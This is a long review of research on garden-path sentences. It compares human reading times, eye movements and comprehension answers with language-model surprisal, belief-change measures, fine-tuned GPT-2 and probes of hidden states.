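People slow down at the disambiguating word far more than a language model's surprisal predicts. The obvious explanation is that readers take time to revise their analysis, and surprisal doesn't measure that work. Three other explanations don't require revision as a separate operation. Models may keep more readings open than people can. Models may also assign words different probabilities than people do. Or difficulty may depend on how much a word changes a reader's beliefs about sentence structure, which surprisal doesn't separate from how predictable the word itself is. Studies from 2026 tested all three.

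### Keeping fewer readings open

If people follow only a few analyses at a time, they will often have lost the correct one before they reach "ran". Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, proved that such a limit makes garden-path effects larger. They model the reader as a particle filter, which holds a fixed number of "particles", each representing one analysis. After every word, the filter weights each particle by how well it predicted the word, then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. An unlikely analysis may not be drawn, in which case the filter loses it permanently.

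In the invented example from earlier, the subject reading (the deer runs) had a probability of 0.05 and the object reading (the man hunts the deer) 0.95. If a hundred people could each hold only one reading, drawn with those odds, ninety-five would hold the object reading. "Ran" would have a surprisal of 13.3 bits for them and 4.3 bits for the other five. The average is 12.8 bits, and with the comma it is 4.4, so the garden-path effect is 8.4 bits instead of 4.3. The average probability that the group gives "ran" hasn't changed, but the average surprisal is higher because the logarithm turns very small probabilities into large numbers.

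Maina-Kilaas and Levy also proved that each further draw raises the expected surprisal, even if the words in between carry no information, because each draw is another chance to lose the less likely analysis. A longer ambiguous phrase should therefore make recovery harder, as Ferreira and Henderson found in people. The recurrent networks that Futrell and colleagues tested did not show this length effect. The increase in surprisal shrinks as the number of particles grows and disappears for a fully parallel reader, so the length effect in people is a separate reason to think that they hold few analyses.

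The effect is largest for a reader who always holds the object reading, at 13.3 minus 4.3, or 9 bits. At about 2 milliseconds per bit, that is a slowdown of 18 milliseconds. Limiting the number of analyses a reader keeps cannot raise the slowdown above this ceiling, which depends on how improbable "ran" is under the object reading.

Timkey and colleagues measured the effect of the limit, and the ceiling, in recurrent neural network grammars. An ordinary language model produces a single probability for the next word, and it is hard to tell which analyses contributed to it. A grammar network produces a separate probability for each parse, meaning each syntactic analysis of the words so far. The overall probability is the average across parses, weighted by how likely each parse is:

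P(word | preceding words) = Σ P(word | parse, preceding words) × P(parse | preceding words)

Even short sentences have too many partial parses to sum over them all, so the researchers used beam search, which keeps only the most probable parses after each word. The beam width is the number of parses kept. A width of 1 simulates a serial reader, and a very large width approximates a fully parallel one.

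The researchers trained 20 networks, using five random starting points for each combination of two training corpora and two parsing strategies. They ran each network at 12 beam widths from 1 to 1,000 on the garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark, and converted surprisal to reading time at the rate that fitted ordinary sentences. Narrow beams gave larger effects, usually largest at widths between 2 and 10, except that a width of 1 gave the smallest effects. A network with only one parse often had a bad one even in the control sentence, and the disambiguating word was then about equally surprising in both versions. At every width, the predicted slowdown was far smaller than the human one.

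Varying the beam width isn't a sufficient test, because even a set of 1,000 parses often lacked the correct reading. Timkey and colleagues therefore constructed two extreme conditions by hand. In one, they forced the network down the garden path by keeping only those of the 1,000 parses that had the first reading. In the other, they guaranteed that the correct reading was available by parsing a version with an unambiguous verb, such as "Because the suspect died the file deserved further investigation", and then putting the original verb, "changed", back into the resulting structures. The predicted slowdown was larger when the network had only the first reading, but in both conditions it was orders of magnitude smaller than the human slowdown.

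The shortfall arises mainly because the networks give the disambiguating word too much probability under a reading that makes it ungrammatical, not because the correct reading is available. A stricter grammar would raise the maximum surprisal, but if it ruled out "ran" altogether, surprisal would be infinite for a reader holding only the object reading, who could continue only by reanalysing the sentence.

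Reading times for ordinary sentences are also evidence against a fixed, narrow limit on how many parses people can hold. Surprisal predicted these times better as the beam widened, with little further gain beyond about 25 parses. If people could hold only a handful of parses, a narrow beam should have worked best for ordinary sentences too.

### Readers who go back

Self-paced reading prevents people from looking back, but in an eye-tracking study they see the whole sentence while a device records where they look. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 368 people reading the benchmark's sentences. They compared the recordings with predictions from 409 sets of surprisal estimates. These estimates came from models including transformers with up to 12 billion parameters, LSTMs, grammar networks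 with various beam widths, and models that randomly forget some of the context.

The researchers separated cases where readers moved straight on from a word and cases where their eyes jumped back. The table gives the garden-path effects at the disambiguating word, averaged over the three standard constructions.

| Measure | People | Closest or largest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word when readers moved straight on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
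| Increase in the rate of backward jumps | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time until readers got past the word, when their eyes jumped back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

When people read on without going back, surprisal predicted roughly the right slowdown. The clearest exception was in main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) sentences, where people slowed by 33 milliseconds on the word after the disambiguating word and GPT-2 predicted 11. Surprisal was a very poor predictor of how often people reread and for how long. Models with more parameters and more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, so their fit to human reading got worse as their word prediction improved.

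A different conversion from bits to milliseconds would not help, because reading times can differ even when surprisal is the same. Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same GPT-2 surprisal in garden-path and ordinary sentences. When readers went back from the word after one with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to move past that later word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences.

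The large slowdown appears when a reader goes back, which suggests that something has failed and needs repair. This is the best evidence in the dispute that people use a separate operation to revise a reading. It is less clear what happens when readers move straight on, because their eye movements would look the same whether they switched easily to the correct reading or missed the problem and kept the first one.

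### Training a model on reading times

All these surprisal values come from networks that learned to predict text, and people's expectations may be different. Yoshida and colleagues investigated whether any neural language model could have surprisal that matches human garden-path effects. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, continuing the models' training using the benchmark's reading times.

At each training step, the researchers estimated the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal from words outside the disambiguating region, used that rate to predict the reading times of all the words, and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error. In early trials, the network reduced the error by lowering the surprisal of ordinary words, which raised the estimated rate and so inflated the predictions for the disambiguating region. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for moving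 the rate away from its starting value.

They tested the network on sentences it had not seen, holding out one pair from each construction in each of 23 rounds. The training sentences shared no ambiguous verbs with the test sentences, and no words from the disambiguating region. The following figures are for GPT-2 small, the best of the three sizes, on the word after the disambiguating word.

| Construction | Share of human slowdown predicted before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
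|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

The fine-tuned model also ranked the constructions by difficulty in the same order as people do, with MV/RR hardest and NP/S easiest. Training on MV/RR alone raised the predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for NP/S and from 18.1 to 48.9 for NP/Z, so what the network learned from one construction carried over to the others. Its surprisal also became a better predictor of reading times in three collections of natural text.

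Performance declined moderately. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 53 to 80 on one collection of texts. Accuracy on a test of grammatical knowledge fell from 82 to 80 percent.

The result refutes the argument that surprisal can't explain garden-path effects because no language model's surprisal has done so. It doesn't show how the fine-tuned network handles the two readings, since Yoshida and colleagues did not examine its internal mechanisms. In the invented example, making "ran" impossible under the object reading raises its surprisal only from 8.59 to 8.64 bits, because the subject reading already supplied nearly all of the word's probability. To raise surprisal much further, a model has to make "ran" less likely under the subject reading too, or give that reading far less weight before "ran" appears. A model that gives the subject reading far less weight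 is more like the badly misled reader in the earlier example, who was more surprised by "ran" but still favored the wrong reading.

The eye-tracking data also pose a problem for this explanation. Ordinary GPT-2 surprisal already predicts about the right slowdown for readers who move straight on. A network with surprisal high enough to match the much larger slowdown in self-paced reading would probably predict too large a slowdown for these readers. One set of probabilities may fit the average reading time but fit neither the times when readers move straight on nor the times when they don't.

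### Can surprisal theory be wrong?

If fine-tuning can make surprisal fit whatever people do, a good fit is no evidence for the theory. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether it can, using a case where people read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Surprisal normally predicts the opposite, because "the senator" makes a verb more predictable. Most researchers attribute the slowdown to memory, because they think the reader has to retrieve "the reporter" from further back.

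After fine-tuning on 24 such pairs, the best model, GPT-2 large, captured only 22 percent of the human effect at the verb, and in most cases the training made surprisal a worse predictor of reading times in natural text. The method can't fit everything with this little data, but Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that more data might remove the limit. They worry that surprisal theory is unfalsifiable in practice if researchers may train the model however they like.

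*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, any pattern of reading difficulty matches the surprisal of some language model, up to a constant for each context. In the proof, each possible next word gets a probability proportional to exp(−difficulty), rescaled so that the probabilities in each context add up to one. The word's surprisal, in natural logarithms, then equals its difficulty plus the constant for that context. A garden-path sentence and its control are different contexts and could have different constants, so the difference in surprisal between them might not match the difference in difficulty. This hardly matters in an actual experiment, because a model can give "ran" nearly any probability it needs in each context and spread the rest over words that no participant saw.

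On Cotterell's account, the theory once made testable predictions because researchers assumed that the relevant model was the one closest to the distribution behind real text. Better models of text should then have predicted reading times better, but Oh and Schuler found that larger transformers predict them worse, which undermines the assumption. Cotterell compares fine-tuning on reading times to the search for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain anomalies in Mercury's orbit and never found. He proposes instead to derive the model from facts about the reader, such as memory limits, that researchers have established without using reading times.

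Another criticism of the choice of language model comes from *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026). As Cotterell describes it, the paper argues that a black-box network can't be used to test a theory of what readers compute, because it brings in assumptions about how they compute it. Cotterell replies that the same objection would apply to any measurement of such a theory.

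The fine-tuning result is still informative despite the proof. The network had to predict sentences with unfamiliar verbs, constructions it had not trained on and separate collections of text, and it could have failed at each. Its successes support a claim about this network and its training, but they are much weaker evidence that all reading difficulty is surprisal.

### Change in belief about structure

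Surprisal may also combine two quantities that affect readers differently. For a given reading, Bayes' rule can be rearranged as follows:

surprisal(word) = log₂ [P(reading | word) / P(reading)] + log₂ [1 / P(word | reading)]

All the probabilities are also conditional on the preceding words. The first term is the change in the reading's log probability, and the second is the word's surprisal if that reading is correct. The sum is the same for every reading, as the invented example shows.

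| Reading | Probability before "ran" | Probability after | Change (bits) | Surprisal under the reading (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.05 | 0.963 | 4.27 | 4.32 | 8.59 |
| Object | 0.95 | 0.037 | −4.70 | 13.29 | 8.59 |
| Average, weighted by probability after | | | 3.94 | 4.65 | 8.59 |

The last row splits the 8.6 bits into 3.9 bits of belief change and 4.7 bits that remain. The belief change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the reader's beliefs before and after the word. The remainder is how unexpected the word still is under the updated beliefs. Levy could equate surprisal with belief change alone because the analyses in that proof include the words themselves, which leaves no remainder.

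With the comma, the belief change is only 0.01 bits and the remainder is 4.32 bits, so nearly all of the garden-path effect is belief change. Many surprising words in ordinary text, such as "microbes" after "the newfound", are merely rare, and their surprisal is nearly all remainder. If a bit of belief change slows readers much more than a bit of remainder, an estimate of the slowdown per bit from ordinary text will be too low for garden paths.

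Evidence from outside garden paths supports the distinction between surprisal and belief change. In *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference*, Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025) had people read misspelled words, which are very improbable as strings of letters but often leave little doubt about the intended word. Reading times followed belief change more closely than surprisal.

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to garden paths by removing the words from the syntactic trees and measuring only how the trees' probabilities changed. They trained a parser based on RoBERTa, a masked language model, on sentences that experts had annotated with their grammatical structure. For "The old man the boat", the parser first receives "The old man" and blanks for the remaining words, and computes a probability for every possible tree over the whole sentence. Then it receives "The old man the" with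 one fewer blank and recomputes the probabilities. Probability should shift from trees in which "man" is a noun to trees in which it is a verb. The blanks match the dashes in the experiment, which showed readers how many words were still to come.

To measure the shift, Zhou and colleagues used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter, α:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ P_after(tree) × [P_after(tree) / P_before(tree)]^(α − 1)

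As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A larger α gives more weight to trees that were improbable and have become probable. The reader whose probability for the correct reading rose from 5 to 96 percent has a divergence of 3.9 bits with α near 1 and 4.2 bits with α = 2. For the more badly misled reader, whose probability rose from 0.1 to 33 percent, the figures are 2.4 and 6.8 bits. Setting α to 2 therefore assigns more difficulty to the more misled reader, which seems right for reading times. But that reader still favors the wrong reading, so a large divergence, like a large surprisal, doesn't prove that the revision is complete.

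When the researchers fitted each measure directly to the garden-path reading times, only belief change ranked all three constructions in the same order as the human data. Its predictions also correlated better with the slowdowns across sentences than those of surprisal or supertag surprisal, and they improved as α increased. When the researchers fitted the measures to ordinary sentences instead, belief change kept the correct order and predicted larger slowdowns than the other measures. Under both methods, though, it predicted smaller slowdowns than people showed.

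The correct order is encouraging but limited evidence, because three constructions have only six possible orders. Within each construction, belief change did no better at predicting which sentences were hardest, and supertag surprisal generally did better. In preliminary tests, a more common tree format and some related measures often failed to match the human pattern, so Cotterell's complaint about free choices applies here too, although the parser was trained on annotated sentences and not on reading times.

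### Which explanations fit together

A limit on the readings a person keeps open is easy to combine with a measure based on belief change. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a high α may work well because people don't maintain unlikely parses. Even with both ideas, reanalysis is still necessary, because a reader who has lost the correct reading needs some way to recover it. Based on the rereading data, readers seem to spend much of their time on this recovery.

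The fine-tuning result is compatible with reanalysis if surprisal theory only predicts how difficult each word will be, since reanalysis could be the mechanism that produces the difficulty. Yoshida and colleagues point out that surprisal theory and reanalysis conflict if the theory also assumes that readers hold the competing structures in mind, because readers would then have no new structure to build afterwards. The evidence favors a mixed account, in which people often adjust their expectations as they read but sometimes fail and have to go back and repair their interpretation. The eye movements support this account better than the low surprisal of untuned models does, because the fine-tuning result shows that the low surprisal is at least partly due to training.

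A transformer passes "ran" through the same layers as any other word, so it has no counterpart to the human slowdown. Its low surprisal doesn't show that it revises easily. The forced garden-path condition suggests that surprisal is low, at least in grammar networks, because they tolerate words that their current reading rules out.

Belief change could separate tolerance from revision. The two invented models at the end of the previous section had the same surprisal at "ran" but different belief changes. The belief change was 0.98 bits for the model that had kept both readings open and then settled on the correct one, and 0.03 bits for the model that treated "ran" as an error and kept the first reading. Zhou and colleagues could calculate belief change because their parser assigns probabilities to whole trees and recomputes them after every word. An ordinary language model only outputs probabilities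 for the next token, so its beliefs about structure are not directly available.

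## Comprehension questions: whether the final reading is correct

Researchers can also check a language model's final reading by asking it a comprehension question. A typical one is "Did the man hunt the deer?", which Christianson and colleagues asked people. A "yes" suggests that the model has kept the first reading.

Surprisal is a poor substitute for comprehension questions. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) compared the surprisal of the disambiguating word in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B with how often people answered questions about each sentence correctly, and found a rank correlation of 0.01.

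### Early tests

Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023), in *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, asked 74 people and four BERT-family models open questions. After MV/RR sentences such as "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team", people correctly named what the player did 32 percent of the time, and the models did so between 2.5 and 32.5 percent of the time. Adding "who was" raised all of their scores to at least 80 percent. The models' wrong answers often copied all or part of the sentence, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model kept the first reading.

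In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tracked how GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa interpreted sentences as they unfolded. They cut 24 sentences from Christianson's experiments into five chunks each, such as "While the man hunted", "the deer", "that was brown and graceful", "ran" and "into the woods". After each chunk they asked a question, in this example whether the man hunted the deer, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

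Before the disambiguating word, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 favored "yes", and so did GPT-2 by a smaller margin. None of the four models switched to "no" at the disambiguating word or by the end of the sentence. With a comma after the first verb, LLaMA-2 did switch to "no", and GPT-2 and Flan-T5 rejected the first reading more often at the end of the sentence than without the comma.

All four models also correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the deer ran. A model that always answers "yes" would get that question right and the question about hunting wrong, but its answers wouldn't change when a comma was added, which is why the comma comparison matters. However, even with the comma, LLaMA-2 favored "yes" on the hunting question until it reached the second verb. Either the comma did not prevent the first reading, or something other than that reading led the model to favor "yes."

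Li and colleagues also trained a probe to extract a syntactic tree from the hidden states of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. By the end of the sentence, the tree had shifted to the correct structure in 4 of the 24 garden paths for GPT-2 and 11 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa recomputes the states of earlier words when later ones arrive and GPT-2 cannot, which may explain part of the difference between the models. But even with the comma, the tree was correct in only 12 of the 24 sentences for GPT-2 and 15 for RoBERTa, so many of the failures on garden paths may have other causes.

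Li and colleagues' last measure used attention heads, which compute attention in parallel within each layer. For each head, they subtracted the attention between "deer" and "hunted" from the attention between "deer" and "ran". In some heads, attention was higher for the correct pair, "deer" and "ran", but LLaMA-2 has 1,600 heads and a few would show this by chance. They call this part exploratory. When Amouyal and colleagues tried a similar measure, its best correlation with human accuracy was 0.19.

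### Syntax, plausibility and the verb

Amouyal and colleagues tested three explanations for why people get these questions wrong, and more than one could be true. Reanalysis may be hard, so readers keep their first reading. Readers may connect a noun to a verb whenever the combination makes sense, regardless of the grammar. Or they may look for an object because a verb like "hunted" seems incomplete without one.

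Each explanation predicts that a different change to the sentence will help. If reanalysis is the problem, reversing the clauses should help, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". If plausibility is the problem, replacing the deer with a child should help. If the verb is the problem, using one that is complete without an object should help, as in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", where the boy washed himself.

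The researchers wrote or borrowed 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunted" and 24 with verbs like "washed". GPT-4 rated the plausibility of the sentences from 1 to 7, and the plausible version had to score at least three points higher than the implausible one. Ten people answered each combination of sentence and question. Every participant read a single test sentence, one word at a time, and had five seconds to answer.

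Each prompt contained four worked examples without garden paths, followed by the whole sentence and the question. A model's score is the average probability it gave to the correct answer across eight versions of the prompt. The table shows percentages for people and five of the models. The control is the version of the sentence with the clauses reversed.

| | Plausible object, garden path | Plausible object, control | Implausible object, garden path | Implausible object, control | Verb like "washed", garden path | Verb like "washed", control |
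|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.3 | 19.8 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 30.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 8.7 | 15.7 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 22.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 12.1 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 38.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 57.0 | 57.0 | 84.5 | 92.1 | 71.2 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 6.0 | 16.7 | 42.1 | 83.1 | 12.3 | 90.1 |
| o1-preview | 68.0 | 43.6 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 99.2 |

People answered simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" correctly 95 percent of the time, so they had read the sentences. The human results support all three explanations. Plausibility had the largest effect. The effect of the garden path itself was clear for verbs like "washed" and for implausible objects, but narrowly missed significance for plausible objects (p = 0.065). How often a verb takes an object in Wikipedia hardly predicted the errors, so the third explanation seems to depend more on the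 kind of verb than on this frequency.

These people did much worse than those in Christianson's experiments. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that the earlier participants learned to deal with garden paths by reading many in one session.

Most of the larger models show the human pattern, and larger models also match people more closely in which individual sentences are hard for them. They differ from people mainly in their accuracy on the easier sentences. For verbs like "washed", GPT-4 was more accurate than people on the controls and less accurate on the garden paths, so its accuracy fell by 60 points between the two, compared with 33 for people. On the same verbs, the accuracy of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, fell by fewer than 8 points. It also had the best overall score, 78 percent.

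The results for the two Gemma models give reason not to treat the answer as a direct measure of how a model parses. The models have the same size and original training, but one was trained further to follow instructions. On verbs like "washed", they do equally well on the controls, but on the garden paths the original model scores 71 percent and the instruction-tuned one 12 percent. A general preference for "yes" would have lowered the control score too, so the further training must have changed something more specific.

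A score on garden paths alone can also mislead because it is the average probability given to the correct answer. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability scores 50 percent, far more than GPT-4's 8.7. Amouyal and colleagues tested a version of OLMo-7B saved early in training, after 8 billion tokens, and it scored between 65 and 67 percent in all six conditions. It beat nearly every fully trained model on the hardest sentences because it answered every question in about the same way.

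### When "yes" is a reasonable answer

A "yes" may also come from ordinary inference, as it often did among Christianson's readers. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer about the deer is "Not necessarily", but they let participants and models choose only "yes" or "no" and counted "yes" as wrong.

When the object was plausible, people answered "yes" about 80 percent of the time even in the control sentences, where the clauses were reversed and there was no garden path. So if we know only that a model answered "yes" when asked whether the man hunted the deer, we can't tell whether it misread the sentence.

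A rough calculation can separate the two sources of error. Suppose that readers keep the first reading of a garden path with probability g, and that readers with the correct structure still answer wrongly with probability i, through inference or carelessness. If i is the same for both versions of the sentence, then:

accuracy on control = 1 − i

accuracy on garden path = (1 − g) × (1 − i)

g = 1 − (accuracy on garden path / accuracy on control)

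For people, g is 33 percent with plausible objects, 14 percent with implausible ones and 52 percent with verbs like "washed". The difference of 6.5 points for plausible objects may therefore understate misreading by a good deal, because most people who parsed the sentence correctly would have said "yes" anyway. But the 33 percent estimate is shaky, because it rests on about 60 correct answers to the garden paths and 89 to the controls, out of 450 each.

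For GPT-4, the corresponding figures are 45, 25 and 73 percent. For o1-preview, they are 3 percent with implausible objects and 8 percent with verbs like "washed", but the calculation doesn't work with plausible objects because g is negative. The model did 24 points better on the garden paths than on the controls, and a lingering first reading can't cause that. Perhaps o1-preview recognized the garden paths as trick sentences and became more careful about inference. More than half of the 45 plausible sets come from Christianson's 2001 paper, so its training data may also have included discussions of them.

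An implausible object makes readers less likely to draw the inference, since few people would suppose that the man was hunting a child. But it also makes them less likely to adopt the first reading. A good score might therefore mean that the reader recovered well or was never badly misled.

Verbs like "washed" are a better solution because they make "yes" plainly wrong. This works best for the grooming verbs that Christianson used. Amouyal and colleagues added verbs such as "turned", "trained" and "grew", and some of those sentences still invite an inference. After "The wheel made weird noises while the mechanic turned", a reader would naturally think the mechanic was turning the wheel. This may be one reason people got only 64 percent of these controls right. Even so, their accuracy was 33 points lower on the garden-path versions, and inference alone can't explain that difference unless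 word order affects inference too.

Another solution is to avoid yes-or-no questions, which Cao and Schuler consider an indirect test. Amouyal and colleagues instead had the models split each sentence into two simpler ones. For the deer sentence, the right answer is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." An automatic check marked an answer wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted".

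Almost all the models got over 90 percent of the controls right on this task, including those with plausible objects. They had evidently parsed these sentences correctly, so most of their "yes" answers to the same controls must have come from inference or a preference for "yes". All the models did worse on the garden paths, which is better evidence of misreading than their answers to the questions. The two tasks also agreed to some extent on individual sentences. When a model split one sentence correctly and another incorrectly, its answers to the yes-or-no questions favored the correctly split one about 70 percent of the time.

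The researchers also asked the image generator DALL-E 3 to draw the sentences. For verbs like "washed", 75 percent of the pictures of garden paths showed the first reading alongside the main clause, such as a boy washing a dog that is barking, compared with 21 percent for the controls. With plausible objects, the figures were 80 percent for garden paths and 76 percent for controls. A picture of someone hunting has to include something to hunt, so drawing doesn't avoid the inference problem.

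### Why GPT-5 scored 46.8 percent

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, extended the test to seven kinds of difficult sentence and 31 models. Four of the seven are garden paths. The others are hard for different reasons:

- Double center-embedding puts one clause inside another inside a third, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat".
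- Depth-charge sentences pile up negations, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which literally means that people can ignore every head injury.
- Interference sentences contain two similar nouns that are easy to confuse, as in "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain".

People averaged 28.3 percent across all seven structures, and no structure was much harder for them than the rest. GPT-5 scored 93.7 percent on the three other structures and 46.8 percent on the garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures mostly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation. They say this still needs testing.

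The results for each type of garden path make the conjecture less convincing. In the new type, NP/VP, a word that looks like a noun turns out to be the verb. The last column shows the gain the researchers report when GPT-5 reasoned with high effort instead of low.

| Type | Garden path and question | People (%) | GPT-5, garden path (%) | GPT-5, control (%) | GPT-5, garden path, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
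| NP/Z | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| NP/S | The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 30 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| NP/VP | The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 19 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| MV/RR | The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 42 | 65 | 98 | 94 |

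NP/Z questions lower the average most, and GPT-5 did even worse on their controls. All 45 NP/Z sets are the plausible ones from the earlier study. They exclude implausible objects and verbs like "washed", so they are the items most open to inference. NP/S questions have a similar problem, because a policeman who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights. GPT-5's answers were scored as correct on barely half of the NP/S controls.

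GPT-5 averaged 64.5 percent on the controls across the four types. The garden path itself therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points, much less than the 47-point gap between garden paths and the other structures. Nearly all of the 18-point drop comes from NP/VP and MV/RR, where accuracy was 35 and 33 points lower than on the controls. The MV/RR result is the clearest evidence of misreading, because GPT-5 answered 98 percent of the controls correctly and nothing in the sentence suggests that the chef hired anyone.

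Amouyal and colleagues propose that a model does better on controls, as humans do, only if it is neither too weak nor too strong, since a very strong model does well on both versions. This fits GPT-5's results on the interference sentences, where it scored 100 percent on both versions, but not on the NP/Z sentences, where it scored about 30 percent on both. Inference explains the equal NP/Z scores better than the model's strength does.

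### Whether reasoning helps

The 46.8 percent is GPT-5's score at low reasoning effort. OpenAI's reasoning models do not let users switch reasoning off, so the researchers compared the low and high settings. High effort raised GPT-5's accuracy by 29 to 55 percentage points on every type of garden path, bringing its average to about 88 percent.

Other models gained much less. o3 improved by 21 points on NP/Z and 2 on MV/RR, where it was already at 95 percent, and o4-mini changed by no more than 3 points on any type. Among the open Qwen-3 models, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 44 points on NP/S and nothing on NP/Z. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 23 points on MV/RR but lost 27 on NP/Z, and the smallest lost 28 to 51 points on every type. The researchers ran each reasoning test with one prompt instead of eight, so the smaller changes may be noise. In their earlier study, asking models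 to write out their reasoning made no significant difference.

GPT-5's largest gain, on NP/Z, is the hardest to interpret. Even with high effort, the model did no better on the controls than on the garden paths. It may have corrected its reading, or it may have treated "no" as the expected answer when a sentence leaves something open. The 29-point gain on MV/RR is better evidence of correction because inference has little effect on those answers. A written chain of thought could help by repeating the ambiguous words, since a causal transformer computes new hidden states for the repeated words. But the published scores cover only the answers, so they don't show whether GPT-5 first misread these sentences and then corrected the error.

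Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about garden-path sentences than about controls, and more about the sentences that people found harder. But the model also often goes back over conclusions it has already reached, sometimes in identical words, so longer reasoning does not necessarily contain a revision.

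GPT-5 is the newest model in these comparisons, and by late 2026 it is no longer among the strongest. Amouyal and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic and only the open Gemma models from Google. Ding's October 2026 study used only publicly downloadable models. The low-effort result is therefore weak evidence about current systems, and models that reason at length may already score too high on these questions for the results to be informative.

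## Both readings inside the network

If a model answers a comprehension question wrongly, it may never have formed the correct reading, or it may have formed it but still answered from its first reading. The answer doesn't show which happened, but the hidden states might. In 2021, researchers began looking for the readings behind a model's output, using a method that still relied on the text the model writes.

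### Sampling, probing and measuring distance

Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, had GPT-2 and an LSTM finish ambiguous openings such as "Even though the band left the party". They sampled 100 completions of each opening and used an automatic parser to sort them by reading. The share of completions in which "the party" is the object of "left" estimates the probability that the model assigns to that reading.

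For NP/Z openings, only 3 percent of GPT-2's completions and 4 percent of the LSTM's had the correct reading, close to the 5 percent in the invented example of the deer. For NP/S openings, the shares were 27 and 19 percent. Once the opening included the disambiguating word, nearly all completions correctly used the noun phrase as a subject. But a quarter of GPT-2's NP/Z completions then had a different error, as in "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned". Here "the tango" is the subject of "began", but the sentence continues as if the main clause were still to come. This error appeared in only 0.01 percent of completions when the opening also had a comma after the first verb. It looks rather like the half-finished repair that Christianson and colleagues described in people.

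Sampling can't show whether the network represents two structures. The 3 percent might come from a second analysis that the network represents weakly, or just from rough statistics about which words tend to follow "the party".

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) looks for the structure itself in the hidden states of two sizes of GPT-2. Its most successful probe works like a parser that builds a tree word by word. It keeps a stack of unfinished pieces of the tree, and at each step it either links the top two pieces, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. A small classifier chooses the action from the hidden states of the main words in those two pieces. In the example, the readings differ in whether the probe links "party" to "left".

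To test whether the network uses this information, they nudged the hidden states in the direction that made the probe favor one parse:

new state = old state + ε × (gradient of the probe's probability for that parse)

Here ε is a small step size, and Eisape and colleagues repeated the step several times. At layer 2 of the smaller GPT-2, nudging the model toward the correct reading made matching continuations about eight times as likely. This was the largest effect, and they describe their effects as small in absolute terms. Two other probe designs also predicted parses but did not steer the model in the expected way, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the network uses the information the probe detects.

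Eisape and colleagues also suggested how a causal transformer can change its parse without changing its earlier states. An older kind of probe measures a distance between each pair of words and connects all the words by the shortest possible tree. After "Even though the band left the party", that tree joins "party" to "left". When "went" arrives, its state is closer to the state of "party" than the state of "left" is, so the tree now joins "party" to "went", even though the states of "party" and "left" are unchanged. They illustrated this with one sentence, and Li and colleagues' later results for GPT-2 suggest that the switch is far from reliable.

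A third method compares hidden states directly, without a trained probe. Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022), in *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, ran 83 garden-path sentences and their controls through the model and measured how far apart the hidden states were at each matching word. They preferred Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences between two vectors across all dimensions, because a few extreme dimensions in GPT-2 can dominate other measures.

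One of their sentences was "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape". The states for the garden path and the control moved apart just before "tried", as expected. They also moved apart at "cave", just before "lit". Until "by" ruled it out, "lit" could have been the captive's next action, as in "the captive walked into the cave lit the torches". The difference in surprisal did not show this ambiguity, because surprisal depends only on how likely the model found the word that actually comes next.

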